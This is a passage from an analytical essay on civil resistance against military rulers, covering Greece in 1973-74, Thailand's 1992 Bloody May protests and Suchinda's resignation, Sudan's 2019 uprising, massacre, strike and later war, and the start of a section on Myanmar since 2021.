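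Military rule ended because of Cyprus. In July 1974 Ioannidis organised a coup against the island's president, Archbishop Makarios, and Turkey then invaded. The Greek military leadership could not respond effectively and handed the government to civilians on 23 July. The events of November 1973 therefore reach only the first step on the outcome scale, since the military disaster in Cyprus brought about the later steps.

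Lialiouti argues that the crackdown was decisive in ending Greek society's passive acceptance of the junta. That may well be true, and it would help explain the joy in the streets when the junta fell. But Greeks who no longer accepted the regime kept working, paying taxes and serving in its army until July. Kouki notes that many analysts thought the dictatorship was stable only a few months before it ended.

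### Why the protest first helped the hardliners

The students withheld very little that the junta needed. Workers joined them in the streets, but no general strike took hold, so the colonels kept their revenue, their ministries and their electricity. The police lost control of part of Athens for a few hours before the army restored it. With the economy running and the soldiers obedient, protest could affect the ruler only by changing the balance of power among his officers.

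Papadopoulos was asking those officers to accept elections on the understanding that he could keep the elections under control. A ruler in this position needs the public to stay quiet. If he tolerates a large protest, hardliners can tell other officers that reform leads to chaos, and if he crushes it, the moderate politicians he needs as partners can no longer be seen with him. Papadopoulos hesitated and then used tanks, so he gave the hardliners their argument and also lost the moderates.

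The hardliners had the advantage because they were organised inside the army. Bonanos divided the officers into supporters of the regime (the most powerful of whom followed Ioannidis), royalists who opposed it, and a neutral majority that would accept any arrangement. With most officers indifferent, a small group with the right commands could decide the outcome. Tzortzis contrasts this with Turkey in 1983, where the top commanders ran the return to elections themselves, had already written the army's privileges into the constitution, and kept control of their junior officers. Street unrest there would presumably have given a hardliner like Ioannidis much less opportunity.

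Greek opponents of the junta disagreed about whether to use the opening. Georgios Rallis, a conservative, wanted to demand specific guarantees of fair elections and boycott them only if Papadopoulos refused. The leaders of the two largest pre-coup parties rejected the whole process as a farce, and Konstantinos Mitsotakis, a future prime minister, later said that any deal would have given the regime an alibi. Tzortzis sides with Rallis. He thinks the politicians mistook Papadopoulos for the entire regime and failed to see the danger from Ioannidis, and that even a flawed election would have given them something to build on. But his own dating of the coup weakens this criticism. If Ioannidis was going to strike in late November whatever happened, the February elections would not have taken place even if students had stayed quiet and politicians had cooperated, unless that cooperation had made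 enough neutral officers unwilling to follow him.

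## Thailand 1992: a massacre in Bangkok and a general's resignation

Thai soldiers, like the Greek troops at the Polytechnic, obeyed orders. Between 18 and 20 May 1992, security forces killed at least 52 people while suppressing protests in Bangkok against the prime minister, General Suchinda Kraprayoon. But Suchinda resigned on 24 May, and no other officer took over the government.

### From the coup to Suchinda's appointment

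On 23 February 1991 a group of generals calling themselves the National Peace-Keeping Council overthrew Chatichai Choonhavan, an elected prime minister whose cabinet was notorious for corruption. Few Thais objected. The stock market rose, particularly after the generals appointed Anand Panyarachun, a respected diplomat and businessman, as prime minister (Englehart 2003, *Democracy and the Thai Middle Class*).

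Opposition grew in November, when the junta's draft constitution provided for an appointed Senate and allowed someone outside parliament to become prime minister. Suchinda, who commanded the army, promised publicly that he would not take the post. The next day about 50,000 people demonstrated anyway, according to *Bloody May* (1992), a report by Asia Watch and Physicians for Human Rights. The junta's assembly passed the constitution in December.

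Five military-backed parties won the election of 22 March 1992, taking 195 seats to their opponents' 165, according to Human Rights Watch (1993). They dropped their first candidate for prime minister, Narong Wongwan, after the American government disclosed that it had refused him a visa over alleged drug trafficking. They then chose Suchinda, who took office on 7 April despite his promise not to. His cabinet included several of the politicians whose unexplained wealth had been the junta's excuse for the coup.

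### Chamlong and the rallies

Chalard Vorachart, a former member of parliament, began a hunger strike the next day. On 20 April opposition parties, students and democracy campaigners brought out 50,000 people, according to *Stealing a Democratic Movement* (Tamada, 2001), but Suchinda took no notice.

The crowds became much larger after Chamlong Srimuang joined the hunger strike on 4 May. Chamlong was a retired major general who had twice won election as governor of Bangkok. He belonged to a strict Buddhist sect, ate one vegetarian meal a day and had a reputation for honesty. In March his party had won 32 of the capital's 35 seats. He said he would fast until Suchinda resigned or he himself starved. In a printed farewell letter, he told supporters that he expected to die within seven days and asked them to take 6 May off work. More than 100,000 people gathered outside parliament that evening,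 and more than 150,000 came out on 8 May.

All five television channels carried joint bulletins claiming that the rallies had ended or that only a few radicals remained, but the newspapers, which the government did not yet control, printed photographs of the crowds. Tamada argues that this clumsy propaganda drew more people to the protests. When Chamlong was asked whether official obstruction was strengthening the movement, he replied that the government had been helping him all along.

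He ended his fast on 9 May. That night the speaker of the lower house announced that the parties had agreed in principle to constitutional amendments, including one requiring the prime minister to be an elected member of parliament. The organisers sent the crowd home early on 11 May and promised to return on the 17th if necessary. The ruling parties then said they had not finally agreed to anything.

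### The shooting

On the evening of 17 May about 200,000 people filled Sanam Luang, the open ground near the Grand Palace, though estimates ranged from 150,000 to 500,000. At about nine o'clock Chamlong and the other organisers led them towards Government House, about two kilometres away. Police had closed Phan Fa Bridge with barbed wire, and they turned water cannon on those who tried to cross. Demonstrators threw stones and later petrol bombs, police beat people with nightsticks, and rioters burned a police station. Suchinda declared a state of emergency shortly after midnight, and soldiers with M-16 rifles opened fire before dawn.

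Troops arrested Chamlong and hundreds of others that afternoon, but by six o'clock about 50,000 people had gathered again on the same avenue. The heaviest shooting came that night, after demonstrators sent two buses into the army's barbed wire. Asia Watch and Physicians for Human Rights reviewed video of soldiers aiming and firing level into the crowd. Doctors treated the wounded in the lobby of the Royal Hotel until soldiers stormed it before dawn, kicking people who lay on the floor. Elsewhere in the city, motorcyclists smashed traffic lights and police booths, and plain-clothes gunmen, presumably police, shot at riders and bystanders.

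Tamada thinks Chamlong intended to provoke bloodshed. Rallies and a street sit-in had not swayed Suchinda, police had blocked the same route on 8 May, and Suchinda was not in Bangkok when the march to his office began. One newspaper reported that the organisers had decided to provoke the government into using force while they still had enough protesters. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Popular Protest Turns Violent in Thai Crackdown*, Chamlong admitted to reporters that he had ordered the march, but he and other leaders blamed outside agitators for the fighting. His intention remains an inference, and there are also grounds for suspecting the government. Commanders had sent police to the bridge without tear gas, and about 5,000 armed soldiers stood near the police station while rioters burned it.

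Amnesty International's *Thailand* gives the official count as 52 dead, 696 injured and 175 missing, and notes that unofficial estimates were considerably higher. Human Rights Watch put the number still unaccounted for at over 200. Green Left's *A whitewash for Thailand's murderers?* put the number officially missing at nearly 1,000, but early lists probably included many of the more than 3,000 people under arrest. The autopsy results available by July leave little doubt about how the troops behaved. Gunshots had caused all 39 deaths they covered, and half of the wounds to the chest and back had entered from behind.

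### Why Suchinda resigned

On the evening of 20 May, King Bhumibol Adulyadej summoned Suchinda and Chamlong. At midnight, television showed both men on their knees as the king rebuked them and told them to settle the conflict by talking. The army's crackdown ended that night. Suchinda announced an amnesty for all offenders and agreed to support the amendment requiring an elected prime minister, and Chamlong asked the demonstrators to go home.

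The timing is good evidence that the king ended the shooting. He had also ordered military leaders out of office in 1973, and his backing had helped Prime Minister Prem Tinsulanonda survive coup attempts in 1981 and 1985. Yet he did not dismiss Suchinda. Tamada points out that the king scolded both men equally, which disappointed the protesters, and that the business daily Phuchatkan described the outcome as a broken dream because Suchinda was staying on.

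The promised amendment mattered more than that headline implied. It would require a prime minister to hold a seat in parliament, and Suchinda had none, so once he accepted it he could hardly expect to stay in office. The audience with the king therefore seems to have settled that he would go, but not when or on what terms. One newspaper reported that the king's privy councillors had met at Prem's house that morning and decided to advise removing Suchinda. The council's president later described a meeting on the 19th instead, at which they left the matter to Prem before the king decided to act himself. If either account is right, the king's even-handed words on television concealed a firmer view among his advisers.

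It is less clear why the king waited more than two days. Tamada suggests that he may have needed time to prepare the army for his intervention, or that he had little sympathy for the protesters. *Thailand's Crisis and the fight for Democracy*, a sharply anti-royalist book, portrays him as a weak man whose main function was to make elite and military power look legitimate. On that view, he gave a useful way out to people who had already decided to end the crisis, and we still need to explain why they wanted it to end.

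Suchinda probably resigned because the shooting had not stopped the protests. About 30,000 people gathered at Ramkhamhaeng University, in the suburbs, on the evening of 19 May, and nearly 100,000 on the 20th, despite the massacre, the ban on gatherings and Chamlong's arrest. Protests were also growing in Chiang Mai, Khon Kaen and Songkhla. Each round of shooting had brought people back angrier. Suchinda would have had to shoot at new crowds in several cities to stay in power by force.

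Somsak Kosaisuk, a leader of the state-enterprise workers, later wrote that union leaders had decided on 20 May to call a strike, beginning with the railways at midday on the 21st. They cancelled it when the shooting stopped. Napaporn Ativanichayapong, in *New Characteristics of the Economic Unionism, 1991-2002*, doubts that they could have carried it out, because the unions were divided and state-enterprise workers had not struck for a broad political cause since 1976. The strike was also due to start too late to explain why the king summoned the two men on the evening of the 20th, unless the palace had heard of the plan.

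After the audience with the king, people withdrew money from military banks and taxi drivers turned away soldiers, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database. These acts must have had little economic effect in four days, but they showed Suchinda that the public had not accepted the king's truce as a reason to keep him in office.

Business owners had their own reasons to want Suchinda gone. Growth had slowed by the end of 1991, and many blamed the coup for the fall in foreign investment and tourism, though Napaporn attributes the slowdown mainly to the Gulf War and weaker world trade. The economy depended on foreign capital, and shooting in Bangkok could drive it away. On 18 May Japan and Australia, both important investors, voiced concern, and Western embassies issued travel warnings. The United States pulled its combat troops out of a joint exercise the next day, but it continued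 some military sales and did not try to hold up World Bank loans. There is no record of a banker or a foreign government telling Suchinda to resign, and some of the same investors had welcomed the 1991 coup because they expected it to bring stability.

The evidence for a split in the army is weaker still. On 20 May rumours spread that rival units were fighting the government's troops to save the protesters. A newspaper quoted an officer at the scene who was angry that his men had shot people when he had ordered only warning shots. After clearing the avenue on the 18th, the government replaced soldiers from the capital's garrison with outside units, perhaps because it doubted the garrison's loyalty or perhaps because the soldiers were tired. Two state television channels broke with the official line on the 20th by showing soldiers using excessive force, so some officials were already distancing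 themselves from Suchinda before the royal audience. It is hard to establish whether senior officers were doing the same. The Defence Ministry released its 605-page report on the killings in 2000, but censors had blacked out more than 60 percent of it, including the names of officers and their units, according to The Japan Times' *Thailand refuses to face its bloody past* (2000).

Suchinda seems to have resigned because he could not end the protests by shooting, and because the king's intervention gave him and his allies a way out. Probably neither would have been enough alone. Without the crowds, the king would have had no crisis to settle, and unarmed crowds facing obedient troops had no obvious way to force Suchinda out. His allies could also manage without him, and after he left, the five ruling parties tried to form another government with the leader of Chart Thai, one of the five, as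 prime minister.

Suchinda's last act in office was to secure a decree putting the amnesty into law. It freed the arrested demonstrators and protected the soldiers who had shot at them. The parliament elected in September revoked it, but by late November lawyers still did not know whether anyone could prosecute the officers.

### Who the protesters were

Many newspapers and scholars described the movement as a middle-class uprising. The political scientist Anek Laothamatas called his 1993 book on it *The Mobile Phone Mob*, because reporters had noticed many mobile phones in the crowd, and they were then expensive. The main statistical evidence is a survey by the Social Science Association of Thailand, which handed out about 2,000 questionnaires at Sanam Luang on the evening of 17 May. Two-thirds of those who answered had university degrees, 46 percent worked for private companies and only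 8 percent were students.

Tamada distrusts these figures because, if 500,000 people attended, as the newspaper that published the survey claimed, more than a third of Bangkok's graduates would have been there. But he accepts a crowd of only 200,000, which lowers the share to about one in seven, high but not absurd. A better objection, which Englehart takes from two Thai scholars, is that the researchers surveyed the crowd in the early evening, when the most office workers were present.

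Lists of the dead and injured give a different picture. White-collar and professional workers made up 38 percent of the 222 casualties Englehart analyses, slightly below their 43 percent share in the Bangkok population figures he uses for comparison. Of the 43 dead on his list, only six were white-collar or professional workers, while 16 were labourers and ten were students. These lists are also biased, because the shooting came late at night and some victims were bystanders.

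The two sources may both be roughly right about different days. Many office workers probably attended the peaceful rallies, while the crowds in the street battles that followed probably included many younger and poorer people. If so, the common account gives the middle class too much credit for the days that mattered most, when people returned to the avenue after soldiers had begun killing protesters.

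Tamada argues that the middle class took the credit from Chamlong, whom both supporters and enemies had regarded as the leader at the time. Business newspapers flattered their readers by calling them the heroes of democracy, while the army's supporters and the rival Democrat Party blamed Chamlong for the deaths. In the September election, his party's seats in Bangkok fell from 32 to 23. Tamada explains convincingly how the crowds first became so large. It is harder to credit Chamlong with the gatherings after his arrest, and Tamada himself regards the people who came out then as the truly voluntary participants.

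Englehart objects that the middle class had no coherent political preferences. Many middle-class people had accepted the coup and admired Anand, whom nobody had elected, and they applauded again when he returned as interim prime minister in June 1992. Englehart concludes that the protests had more to do with Suchinda's broken promise and corrupt allies than with democratic procedure. This explains why people accepted Anand but not Suchinda, though neither was elected. But it underrates the constitutional demands, since people had protested against the draft constitution's provision for an unelected prime minister before Suchinda broke his word.

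More than half of the union representatives in one survey took part in the protests, according to Workers' Liberty's *Background to the Thai coup* (2017), and unionised bus conductors let demonstrators ride free. But workers tended to come as individuals, and the junta had done much to prevent organised participation. It banned unions in state enterprises in 1991 and made several national labour leaders senators. One of the leaders who supported Suchinda received 11 million baht from the army for free concerts on 17 May, intended to draw people away from the rally.

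The political scientist Andrew Brown contests the claim that May 1992 showed that the working class lacked power. According to civilresistance.info's summary, he thinks commentators expect workers to act as a single united body. In *Industrial workers, political space and the state in Thailand*, he treats labour's exclusion from official politics as a result of class struggle rather than a sign that there is none. The ban on state-enterprise unions supports his view, since a junta has little reason to suppress unions that pose no threat. But his argument does not show that organised labour forced Suchinda out.

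### How long the result lasted

Thailand passes all three steps of the outcome scale. Suchinda resigned, and Anand's interim government moved key commanders to inactive posts. After the September election Chuan Leekpai, a civilian politician, became prime minister. Chavalit Yongchaiyudh, the prime minister in 1997, was a former army commander, but he had reached office through electoral politics and had opposed Suchinda in 1992. In 1997 parliament approved a more democratic constitution, which Englehart attributes largely to the currency crisis and politicians' wish to reassure foreign investors. Civilian governments continued until the 2006 coup.

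An earlier Thai uprising had won just as quickly, but its results were less durable. In October 1973 students led hundreds of thousands of people against Field Marshals Thanom Kittikachorn and Praphat Charusathien. Soldiers opened fire, but the army commander refused Praphat's order to crush the movement. The army split far more clearly than it did in 1992. Both rulers went into exile, and civilians governed after the election of 1975. In October 1976, however, police and military-backed gangs killed at least 46 people at Thammasat University, and the army took power again. By October 1978 a general was prime minister, so the 1973 uprising fails the third step.

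## Sudan 2019: sit-in, massacre, general strike and a shared government that did not last

Sudanese civilians had helped bring down two military rulers before they rose against a third, Omar al-Bashir, in December 2018. Both earlier uprisings relied heavily on strikes, and after each one another officer seized power within five years.

### The precedents of 1964 and 1985

General Ibrahim Abboud took power in 1958, when a prime minister with a deadlocked parliament handed him the government. In October 1964 police killed a student, Ahmad al-Qurashi, during clashes at the University of Khartoum. Young (2020) recounts in *Sudan Uprising* that a front of professionals then led a week of strikes and demonstrations, some of the army's lower ranks joined in, and the regime quickly collapsed. The professionals chose a senior civil servant as prime minister, and the army kept no formal role in the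 government. Colonel Jaafar Nimeiri seized power in a coup in May 1969, so the uprising missed the third step of the outcome scale by five months.

Trade unions and small left-wing parties led the revolt against Nimeiri in 1985. His defence minister deposed him that April, while Nimeiri was visiting Washington. Generals governed alongside a civilian cabinet for a year and then held the elections they had promised. In 1989 Bashir, then a brigadier, joined with the National Islamic Front, an Islamist party, to overthrow the elected government. This uprising therefore also fails the third step.

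Bashir's party knew how his predecessors had fallen. According to Young, it replaced the left-wing unions with ones run by the party or employers, jailed or dismissed the leaders of independent associations, and made civil servants sign loyalty oaths. It distrusted the army, which had let two rulers fall, so it enlarged the intelligence service and built up militias.

### Professionals, neighbourhoods and a coalition

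By 2018 the railwaymen and the tenant farmers of the Gezira irrigation scheme no longer had strong unions. The Sudanese Professionals Association (SPA), a coalition of doctors, engineers, lawyers, journalists and others, partly took their place. International Crisis Group's *Safeguarding Sudan’s Revolution* (2019) dates the SPA's founding to 2014, Human Rights Watch to 2016 and Young to June 2018. It first campaigned for a higher minimum wage. Young stresses that its educated members had few links with manual workers.

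Resistance committees, small groups of mostly young people, organised protest in the neighbourhoods. Khartoum had about 30 of them when the uprising began. On 1 January 2019 the SPA and 21 other organisations, including political parties and some armed groups, signed a declaration demanding Bashir's immediate departure and a transitional government. The signatories became the Forces for Freedom and Change (FFC), the coalition that later negotiated with the generals.

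The FFC kept its leaders' names secret and insisted on peaceful marches because security forces had killed an estimated 200 young people in Khartoum in September 2013. It called some strikes but, according to Young, decided not to halt the economy because it feared losing ordinary people's support. Strikes therefore mattered less in Bashir's fall than in Abboud's or Nimeiri's.

### The sit-in and Bashir's removal

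Bashir's government raised bread prices in the provinces first because it feared protest in the capital. Protests began in the provinces. People in Damazin, in the south-east, demonstrated on 13 December 2018 after the price of bread tripled. By the time the movement reached the railway town of Atbara on 19 December, crowds were demanding a new government. Women outnumbered men at some of the protests, although the courts could sentence women to lashes for wearing trousers in public.

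Security forces killed about 140 protesters before Bashir fell, according to a doctors' group that Human Rights Watch cites. The protests did not stop much work, but policing them was expensive. International Crisis Group reports that four months of overtime for police and other agencies had depleted state funds by April, while inflation ran as high as 70 percent.

Bashir's allies began to look for a way out. On 22 February 2019 the intelligence chief, Salah Gosh, told journalists that Bashir would give up leadership of the ruling party and not stand for president in 2020. Later that day Bashir instead declared a state of emergency and appointed military officers to govern all 18 states. Ruling-party sources told International Crisis Group that Gosh soon began working in earnest to remove him.

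On 6 April, the anniversary of the 1985 uprising, a huge march reached the army's headquarters in Khartoum, and protesters set up camp outside. When intelligence officers attacked them the next day, a navy captain had a gate opened so that people could shelter inside. He told others to lie down while his men fired over them at the attackers. Young reports that about a hundred soldiers helped the protesters over the next two days, and that at least two of the soldiers died. Many junior and middle-ranking soldiers shared the protesters' anger about the economy.

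These soldiers defected, but the senior commanders removed Bashir. On 10 April his security committee deliberated for an hour, cut off his telephone and replaced his bodyguards. The defence minister, Ahmed Awad Ibn Auf, announced Bashir's arrest the next day.

General Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, later claimed much of the credit. He commanded the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF), which grew out of the Janjaweed militias of the war in Darfur. He said Bashir had ordered him on 9 April to clear the sit-in within 48 hours and that he had refused. This would be the clearest case of a refused order in the uprising, but the account is Hemedti's own, and it made him briefly popular. Young finds it more credible that most senior commanders had already decided to drop Bashir, or that Gosh had persuaded them to.

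The sit-in still affected the generals' decision. Young says the commanders feared that the lower ranks would not kill people on the scale Bashir wanted, and knew that members of their own families were among the protesters. A hundred disobedient soldiers could not have overthrown the government, but they showed the generals that more might disobey if ordered to kill protesters. Foreign backers also mattered. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Egypt distrusted Bashir's ties to Islamists and to Qatar. The UAE had stopped supplying fuel in December, and International Crisis Group says the Gulf monarchies gave the plotters their approval.

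### Negotiating with the generals

The commanders had removed Bashir to keep power, so the protesters continued their sit-in. Ibn Auf resigned after one day, and Gosh resigned on 13 April. General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan took over the new Transitional Military Council, with Hemedti as his deputy.

Saudi Arabia and the UAE quickly offered $3 billion in aid, including $500 million for the central bank, according to The Jordan Times' *US and African envoys push for Sudan solution*. The money partly protected the council from the economic crisis that had weakened Bashir.

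By mid-May the two sides had agreed in principle on a three-year transition, a cabinet chosen largely by the FFC and a 300-seat legislature in which the coalition would hold 67 percent of the seats. They could not agree on who would control the Sovereign Council, which would stand above the cabinet. Some generals also thought they had conceded too much, and the military council suspended the talks on 16 May.

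The FFC responded with a two-day general strike on 28 and 29 May. According to Dabanga's *AFC*, organisers claimed that nearly every professional sector had stopped, including ports, power and water companies, banks and hospitals. International Crisis Group says the strike shut down much of the country and reached ministries and the central bank. Young, who was in Khartoum, saw wide support but little effect on communications, water, petrol or the airport, and only partial disruption to banking and electricity. These accounts are compatible if many people stayed away but enough worked to keep essential services running. The National Umma Party, one of the coalition's largest members, refused to take part, and the generals made no concessions.

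### The massacre of 3 June

At about five in the morning on 3 June, near the end of Ramadan, the RSF led police and other forces in an attack on the sit-in. Witnesses told Human Rights Watch that police first tried to clear a barricade but retreated when protesters threw stones. RSF men then came forward and opened fire. They chased people into university buildings and clinics, beat and raped protesters, and burned tents. Two witnesses told Human Rights Watch they had seen soldiers throwing bodies into the Nile, and bodies with gunshot wounds were later recovered from the river, tied to bricks.

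A doctors' group counted 124 dead across the country between 3 and 18 June. A government committee admitted to 87 deaths up to 10 June but attributed only 17 to the sit-in. Human Rights Watch could not establish the full number. Dozens of people were missing, and the committee produced no evidence for its lower figure, so the doctors' count is more reliable.

Regular soldiers did not protect the sit-in as some had in April. One soldier told Human Rights Watch that hundreds of RSF and police vehicles had surrounded the army's bases and cut the troops off from the protesters, and that his unit had orders to stay inside. Navy personnel beat people who tried to enter their compound. Some soldiers, including a few from the RSF, did intervene to stop abuses.

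The military council's spokesman first said that the forces had targeted only criminals in a nearby area known as Colombia. He later admitted that the council had ordered commanders to plan the dispersal of the sit-in, and blamed "mistakes" in carrying it out. On 4 June Burhan cancelled everything the two sides had agreed and announced elections within nine months.

The authorities also shut down the internet until July. Organisers had to rely on the neighbourhood committees and on text messages and phone calls, though mobile networks were also unreliable.

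### The June strike

The SPA called an indefinite general strike from Sunday 9 June, the first working day after the holiday that ends Ramadan. It asked people to stay at home and avoid the RSF, and said this was the quickest way to bring down the military council. Shops closed and the streets of Khartoum emptied. An SPA activist quoted in *General strike launched in Sudan after security crackdown* (Hatoum and Magdy, 2019) said that all private banks and some state banks had joined.

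The strike also reached parts of the state. Sudan Tribune's *Four killed during the first day of Sudan’s general strike* (2019) reports that judicial staff disrupted the courts and prosecutors' offices, newspapers did not appear and flights stopped at Khartoum airport. The cities of Wad Madani and Port Sudan took part. The central bank announced it would not strike, but many of its employees stayed away, according to Guardian reporting reproduced in ffm-online's *Sudan we are alone* (2019).

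The authorities fought the strike with arrests, replacement workers and denials. An airport worker told Hatoum and Magdy that intelligence officers and the RSF had detained dozens of his colleagues and that new staff had taken their place. The state news agency insisted that everybody had come to work. Four people died in Khartoum on the first day, some of them at neighbourhood barricades.

The strike weakened a little on the second day. Hatoum and Magdy (2019), in *Sudan's military blames protest leaders for escalation of strike*, observed visibly more traffic in Khartoum, although shops stayed shut. *Sudan Flash Update 4* (2019), from the United Nations humanitarian office (OCHA), reported that the port and customs offices at Port Sudan had reopened at reduced capacity. This was a serious gap in the strike because ports matter a great deal to a government short of foreign currency.

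On the evening of 11 June an Ethiopian envoy, Mahmoud Dirir, announced that the FFC would end the strike, that talks would resume and that the generals would release political prisoners. The coalition asked people to go back to work the next day.

### Whether the strike forced the generals to share power

Young thinks the June strike showed that the generals could not rule alone. The best evidence is that on 9 June, the first day of the strike, the council said it was willing to return to talks and seemed to offer a small concession. Five days earlier, Burhan had rejected the talks.

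But the council was already under pressure from abroad. The African Union had suspended Sudan on 6 June, and the Ethiopian prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, had flown to Khartoum on the 7th to mediate. On the 9th, a council member, Lieutenant General Jamaleddine Omar, publicly called road closures and barricades a "full-fledged crime" and said the army and the RSF had increased their presence across the country.

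The generals did not accept shared rule while the strike lasted. Nearly two weeks after it ended, they were still asking Ethiopia and the African Union for a joint plan. Protest leaders replied that the two proposals were already a single plan, according to Arab News' *Sudan protesters dispute generals’ take on transition plans* (2019). If lost output or missing civil servants had forced the generals to accept shared rule, they would probably not have resumed bargaining once people were back at work.

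People familiar with the negotiations said the breakthrough came at a secret meeting on 29 June at a Sudanese businessman's home. The Christian Science Monitor's *Sudan* (2019), an Associated Press report, says that Burhan, Hemedti and protest leaders met there with diplomats from the United States, Britain, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The diplomats pressed both sides to accept the African Union and Ethiopian proposals, and after more than three hours the two sides agreed to work out a deal within days.

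Tens of thousands of people marched the next day, the largest turnout since the massacre, and security forces killed at least ten of them. International Crisis Group regards this march as especially important in bringing the generals back to negotiations. That is hard to accept in full, because the generals had met the protest leaders the day before the march. Protest leaders told the Associated Press that they went ahead partly because they needed time to prepare their followers for an agreement. The prospect of the march may still have influenced the meeting, and the turnout made it riskier for the generals to back out. The parties announced a deal on 5 July.

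The evidence for foreign pressure is strong because officials on several sides described it. Two Egyptian officials said the White House had asked Cairo to help secure a deal and had sent Saudi Arabia and the UAE the same message. These governments financed the council, and the two Gulf states had particular influence over Hemedti. A Sudanese military official said the Americans offered a guarantee that nobody on the council would stand trial for the June killings. The officials all spoke anonymously and had some reason to exaggerate the importance of diplomacy, but their accounts fit the order of events.

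Civilian action and foreign pressure were partly connected, though. The massacre embarrassed the council's patrons, and some diplomats told International Crisis Group that this was why the Gulf states moved towards a negotiated settlement. The strike then showed the patrons that the killings had not restored order. It probably helped stop the generals from carrying out Burhan's threat to appoint their own government. There is much weaker evidence that it forced them to accept the July terms.

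### What the generals conceded

Under the agreement signed on 17 July, an 11-member Sovereign Council would oversee a 39-month transition, followed by elections. The generals chose five members, the FFC chose five, and the two sides agreed on the eleventh, a civilian. A general would chair the council for the first 21 months and a civilian for the remaining 18. A constitutional declaration, signed in final form on 17 August, set out the details. The FFC nominated the economist Abdalla Hamdok as prime minister, and he selected most of the ministers from its lists. The military chose the defence and interior ministers.

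Much of this resembled what the two sides had agreed in May. The coalition gained a narrow civilian majority on the Sovereign Council, but it gave up its demand for a fully civilian government and accepted a general as chairman. The parties also postponed the legislature, in which the coalition was to hold two-thirds of the seats. The strike, the march and the diplomacy therefore largely restored a bargain that the generals had tried to cancel by force.

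### The decision to stop after three days

The argument against calling off the strike is that it ended before the generals had agreed to any division of power. The SPA had said that the strike would continue until the military council fell, but it ended after three days in return for talks and the release of prisoners. Once banks and courts reopened, the council could delay without losing much, and it did. Young makes a broader criticism, arguing that public anger at the massacre had put the FFC in a commanding position, and that it "failed to capitalize" on this and gave in to the generals.

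Organisers gave more than one reason for stopping the strike. DW's *Sudan talks resume as protest strike ends* (2019) quotes an opposition leader, Khaled Omar, telling a television channel that the suspension was "not tied to any specific political developments". But Human Rights Watch says the coalition agreed to call off strike action if the council met certain conditions, including freeing political prisoners. Omar may have wanted to avoid appearing to have traded the strike for a promise. Arab News' *Sudan rivals agree to new talks as protest strike ends* (2019) reports that the coalition had also threatened to name its own candidates for a ruling body, but returned to negotiations instead.

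The strike's leaders also had practical reasons to stop. Traffic was picking up, the main port had partly reopened, and the authorities were arresting strikers and bringing in replacements. After months of high inflation, many Sudanese were living from day to day. If the strike had collapsed in its second week, the generals would have seen that they could outlast the next one. By calling it off early, the leaders at least kept the threat of another strike.

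The coalition was also at risk of splitting. American and Arab diplomats contacted its factions individually, and some factions threatened to negotiate separately with the generals. A longer strike might have produced better terms, but it might also have broken up the FFC. The critics' strongest point is the narrower one that the organisers could have held out for written terms on the Sovereign Council before telling people to go back to work. Nobody tested whether the generals would have given them.

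### A second armed force

In 1964 and 1985, a military ruler had little chance of staying in power once the army stopped protecting him. By 2019 the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) could also decide whether a ruler stayed in power. International Crisis Group cites estimates of the RSF's strength ranging from 30,000 to 50,000 men. A 2017 law had put the RSF directly under the president, who wanted protection against his own army.

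The RSF did not depend on the state for all its money. Hemedti controlled gold mines in Darfur and a group of companies, and Saudi Arabia and the UAE paid for his troops in Yemen. Some of this money apparently went straight to the security forces' accounts, with little or no treasury oversight. A strike that closed banks and ministries in Khartoum could not stop gold mining in Darfur or payments from Abu Dhabi. The RSF comes close to being the kind of independently funded protector described in the main objection to Sharp.

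The RSF's recruits also had fewer reasons to sympathise with the protesters. Most of its core fighters were Arabs from Darfur, and others came from Kordofan and from neighbouring countries such as Chad. Poor families saw service in Yemen as a way to earn money. A man could make up to $10,000 from one offensive deployment, and some men paid bribes to go. The protesters' appeals worked best on soldiers who had relatives and friends in the crowd, and few RSF men in Khartoum did. In a video from 3 June, a soldier mocked captured protesters by telling them the RSF had faced rebels in Darfur.

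The RSF's most important effect was on the regular army. In April, a few soldiers could protect the sit-in by opening a gate and firing at its attackers. In June, soldiers who wanted to do the same would have had to fight their way past the RSF, which had surrounded their bases. A parallel force therefore makes defection more dangerous for other troops, even if it cannot make them loyal. Army officers could no longer stand aside and let the ruler fall, because the RSF would still be there, and removing it would have meant starting a war in the capital.

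A second armed force does not necessarily make a ruler safe. Bashir built up the RSF to guard himself, but it protected its own commander, Hemedti, first, and he abandoned Bashir when it suited him. The RSF also could not govern, because it lacked the officials to run the ministries and the foreign recognition that Sudan needed to get loans and debt relief. The generals still needed civilians, which helps explain why they agreed to share the government even after the massacre had cleared the sit-in. But the August declaration let them keep the RSF and left it separate from the army, although protesters had demanded its dissolution. In the negotiations, Hemedti resisted army generals' proposals to unify the forces.

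### The coup and the war

The civilians in the new government did not control the troops or a large part of the economy. According to Young, by March 2020 they had still not appointed the legislature or reached agreements with the main rebel movements. He warned that the uprising would end like those of 1964 and 1985 unless civilians could overcome the military's power.

On 25 October 2021, weeks before a civilian was due to take over as chairman of the Sovereign Council, Burhan dissolved the council and the cabinet, and soldiers detained Hamdok. Hemedti supported the coup. Resistance committees organised marches and strikes against it, and the United States and the World Bank suspended aid. Burhan reinstated Hamdok in November under a new agreement, but protesters rejected it as a cover for military rule, and Hamdok resigned in January 2022. Security forces killed more than a hundred people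 in the protests that followed the coup.

The protests and the loss of aid prevented Burhan from forming a stable government. In December 2022 the generals signed an outline agreement with civilian parties to return power to civilians and bring the RSF into the army. Burhan and Hemedti could not agree on how fast to merge the forces or who would command the combined force. On 15 April 2023 the army and the RSF went to war in Khartoum.

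Sudan's 2019 uprising passes only the first step of the outcome scale. Bashir left, but the armed forces never gave up power, and in April 2024 Burhan was ruling from Port Sudan while the RSF held much of the capital. The war between the two forces has driven more than ten million people from their homes. The army recaptured Khartoum in the spring of 2025, and in October the RSF took El Fasher, the army's last stronghold in Darfur. By the end of that year each force had its own government, and Sudan was in effect divided between them.

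## Myanmar since 2021: mass refusal by civil servants that did not remove the generals

Public employees in Myanmar defied a new junta for far longer than the four days that German officials defied Kapp in 1920. Hundreds of thousands refused to work, many of them for years, but the junta's leader, Senior General Min Aung Hlaing, still rules the country. The party of Aung San Suu Kyi, who led the civilian government, had won the November 2020 election in a landslide. The army alleged fraud, and on 1 February 2021, the day parliament was due to confirm the results, it arrested Suu Kyi before dawn and Min Aung Hlaing seized power.

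### From the hospitals to the whole civil service

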